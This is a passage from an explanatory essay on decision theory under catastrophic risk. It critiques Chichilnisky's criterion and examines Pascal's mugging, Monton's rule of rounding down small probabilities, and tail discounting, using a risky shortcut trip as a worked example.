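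Chichilnisky rejects this for some choices. In her view, someone might refuse any risk of death, however small, to get one cent instead of half a cent, yet accept a small risk for a billion dollars or a cure for cancer. But people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road for a trivial reason, and most would defend doing so.

Some of her evidence also points to a different fault, in how losses are measured. She notes that losing all of America's irrigation water and agricultural produce would reduce its gross domestic product by at most about 2.5%, and takes this as a sign that standard methods undervalue catastrophes. The figure is far too low because market prices are a bad measure of what a country without food would suffer. It doesn't involve probabilities, and a better cost function would correct it within expected utility.

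Her own criterion is hard to apply to the catastrophes discussed here. She proves that it agrees with expected utility whenever the probabilities of the events considered have a lower limit, as they do in the shortcut, which has only two outcomes. The extra term matters only when there are infinitely many states with ever smaller probabilities.

Suppose a trip meets exactly one of hazards 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as likely as the one before, and λ = 0.999. If every hazard beyond the hundredth causes a loss of 1,000,000, the limit term adds 1,000 to the trip's expected loss, although their combined probability is below 10⁻³⁰. The term adds nothing if only hazard 13 causes that loss, although its probability is about 1 in 8,000. The limit term therefore gives extra weight only to the tail of the list, not to a catastrophe that might plausibly happen.

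### Rounding down small probabilities

Other philosophers worry that expected utility gives tiny probabilities too much weight. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for the dollar in your wallet and promises to return a billion dollars tomorrow. If you think there is more than a 1 in a billion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, handing over the dollar has a positive expected value. For almost any fixed level of doubt, the stranger can make the expected value positive by promising more money.

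Weighted distances have the same weakness when costs have no limit. Suppose someone adds a disaster that costs 10³⁰ to the list of outcomes, and the model's probability for it is wrong by 10⁻²⁰. That entry adds 10 billion to the weighted distance, compared with the shortcut's 99.9, so the evaluation depends almost entirely on the most speculative number in it.

One response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Unlike expected utility, this rule neglects rare events, because the same threshold applies to every choice. Bradley Monton defended a version in 2019 and derived his threshold from the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Monton would pay 50 dollars to play, which is the value of the first 50 terms, so his threshold is just below 1 in 2⁵⁰,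 or about 1 in 10¹⁵.

Applying a threshold to each decision separately goes wrong when many small risks add up. With a threshold of 1 in a million, an agent would ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe on every trip, and over 100 million trips it should expect ten catastrophes. Richard Chappell gives a case with many agents, in which an asteroid is approaching and each of a billion people could reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion by making a moderate sacrifice. If everyone rounds that reduction down to zero, nobody will make the sacrifice.

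The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. If one divides the shortcut's landslides into 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, all of them fall below the threshold. A version called tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the extreme ends whose combined probability is below the threshold.

Below the threshold, the rule gives no guidance. An agent that rounds down is indifferent between two otherwise identical missiles with chances of 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion of stopping the asteroid. It could restore the discarded probabilities to break the tie, but then it is hard to say why they didn't matter before. Another problem arises just above the threshold, in a series of gambles where each has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a prize a billion times larger. If each gamble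 is better than the one before, the final gamble is better than the first, however small its chance. But rounding down makes the final gamble worthless, so at some point in the series a minute drop in probability has to outweigh any increase in the prize.

Monton offers a more modest defence, arguing that people can't assign well-founded probabilities to remote possibilities, so decisions shouldn't depend on small differences between those probabilities. This fits Pascal's mugging well, because a second stranger might offer twice as much tomorrow to anyone who still has a dollar, and the evidence doesn't show which of the two unlikely stories deserves more belief.

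After 1,000 safe trips on the shortcut, the rule of three allows any probability of catastrophe from zero to 3 in 1,000, so the evidence can't separate the model's figure from the true one. But it supports rounding down to zero no more than rounding up to 3 in 1,000. Rounding down loses the agent an average of 2,990 per trip if the true figure is 3 in 1,000, while rounding up loses it 10 per trip if there is no danger.
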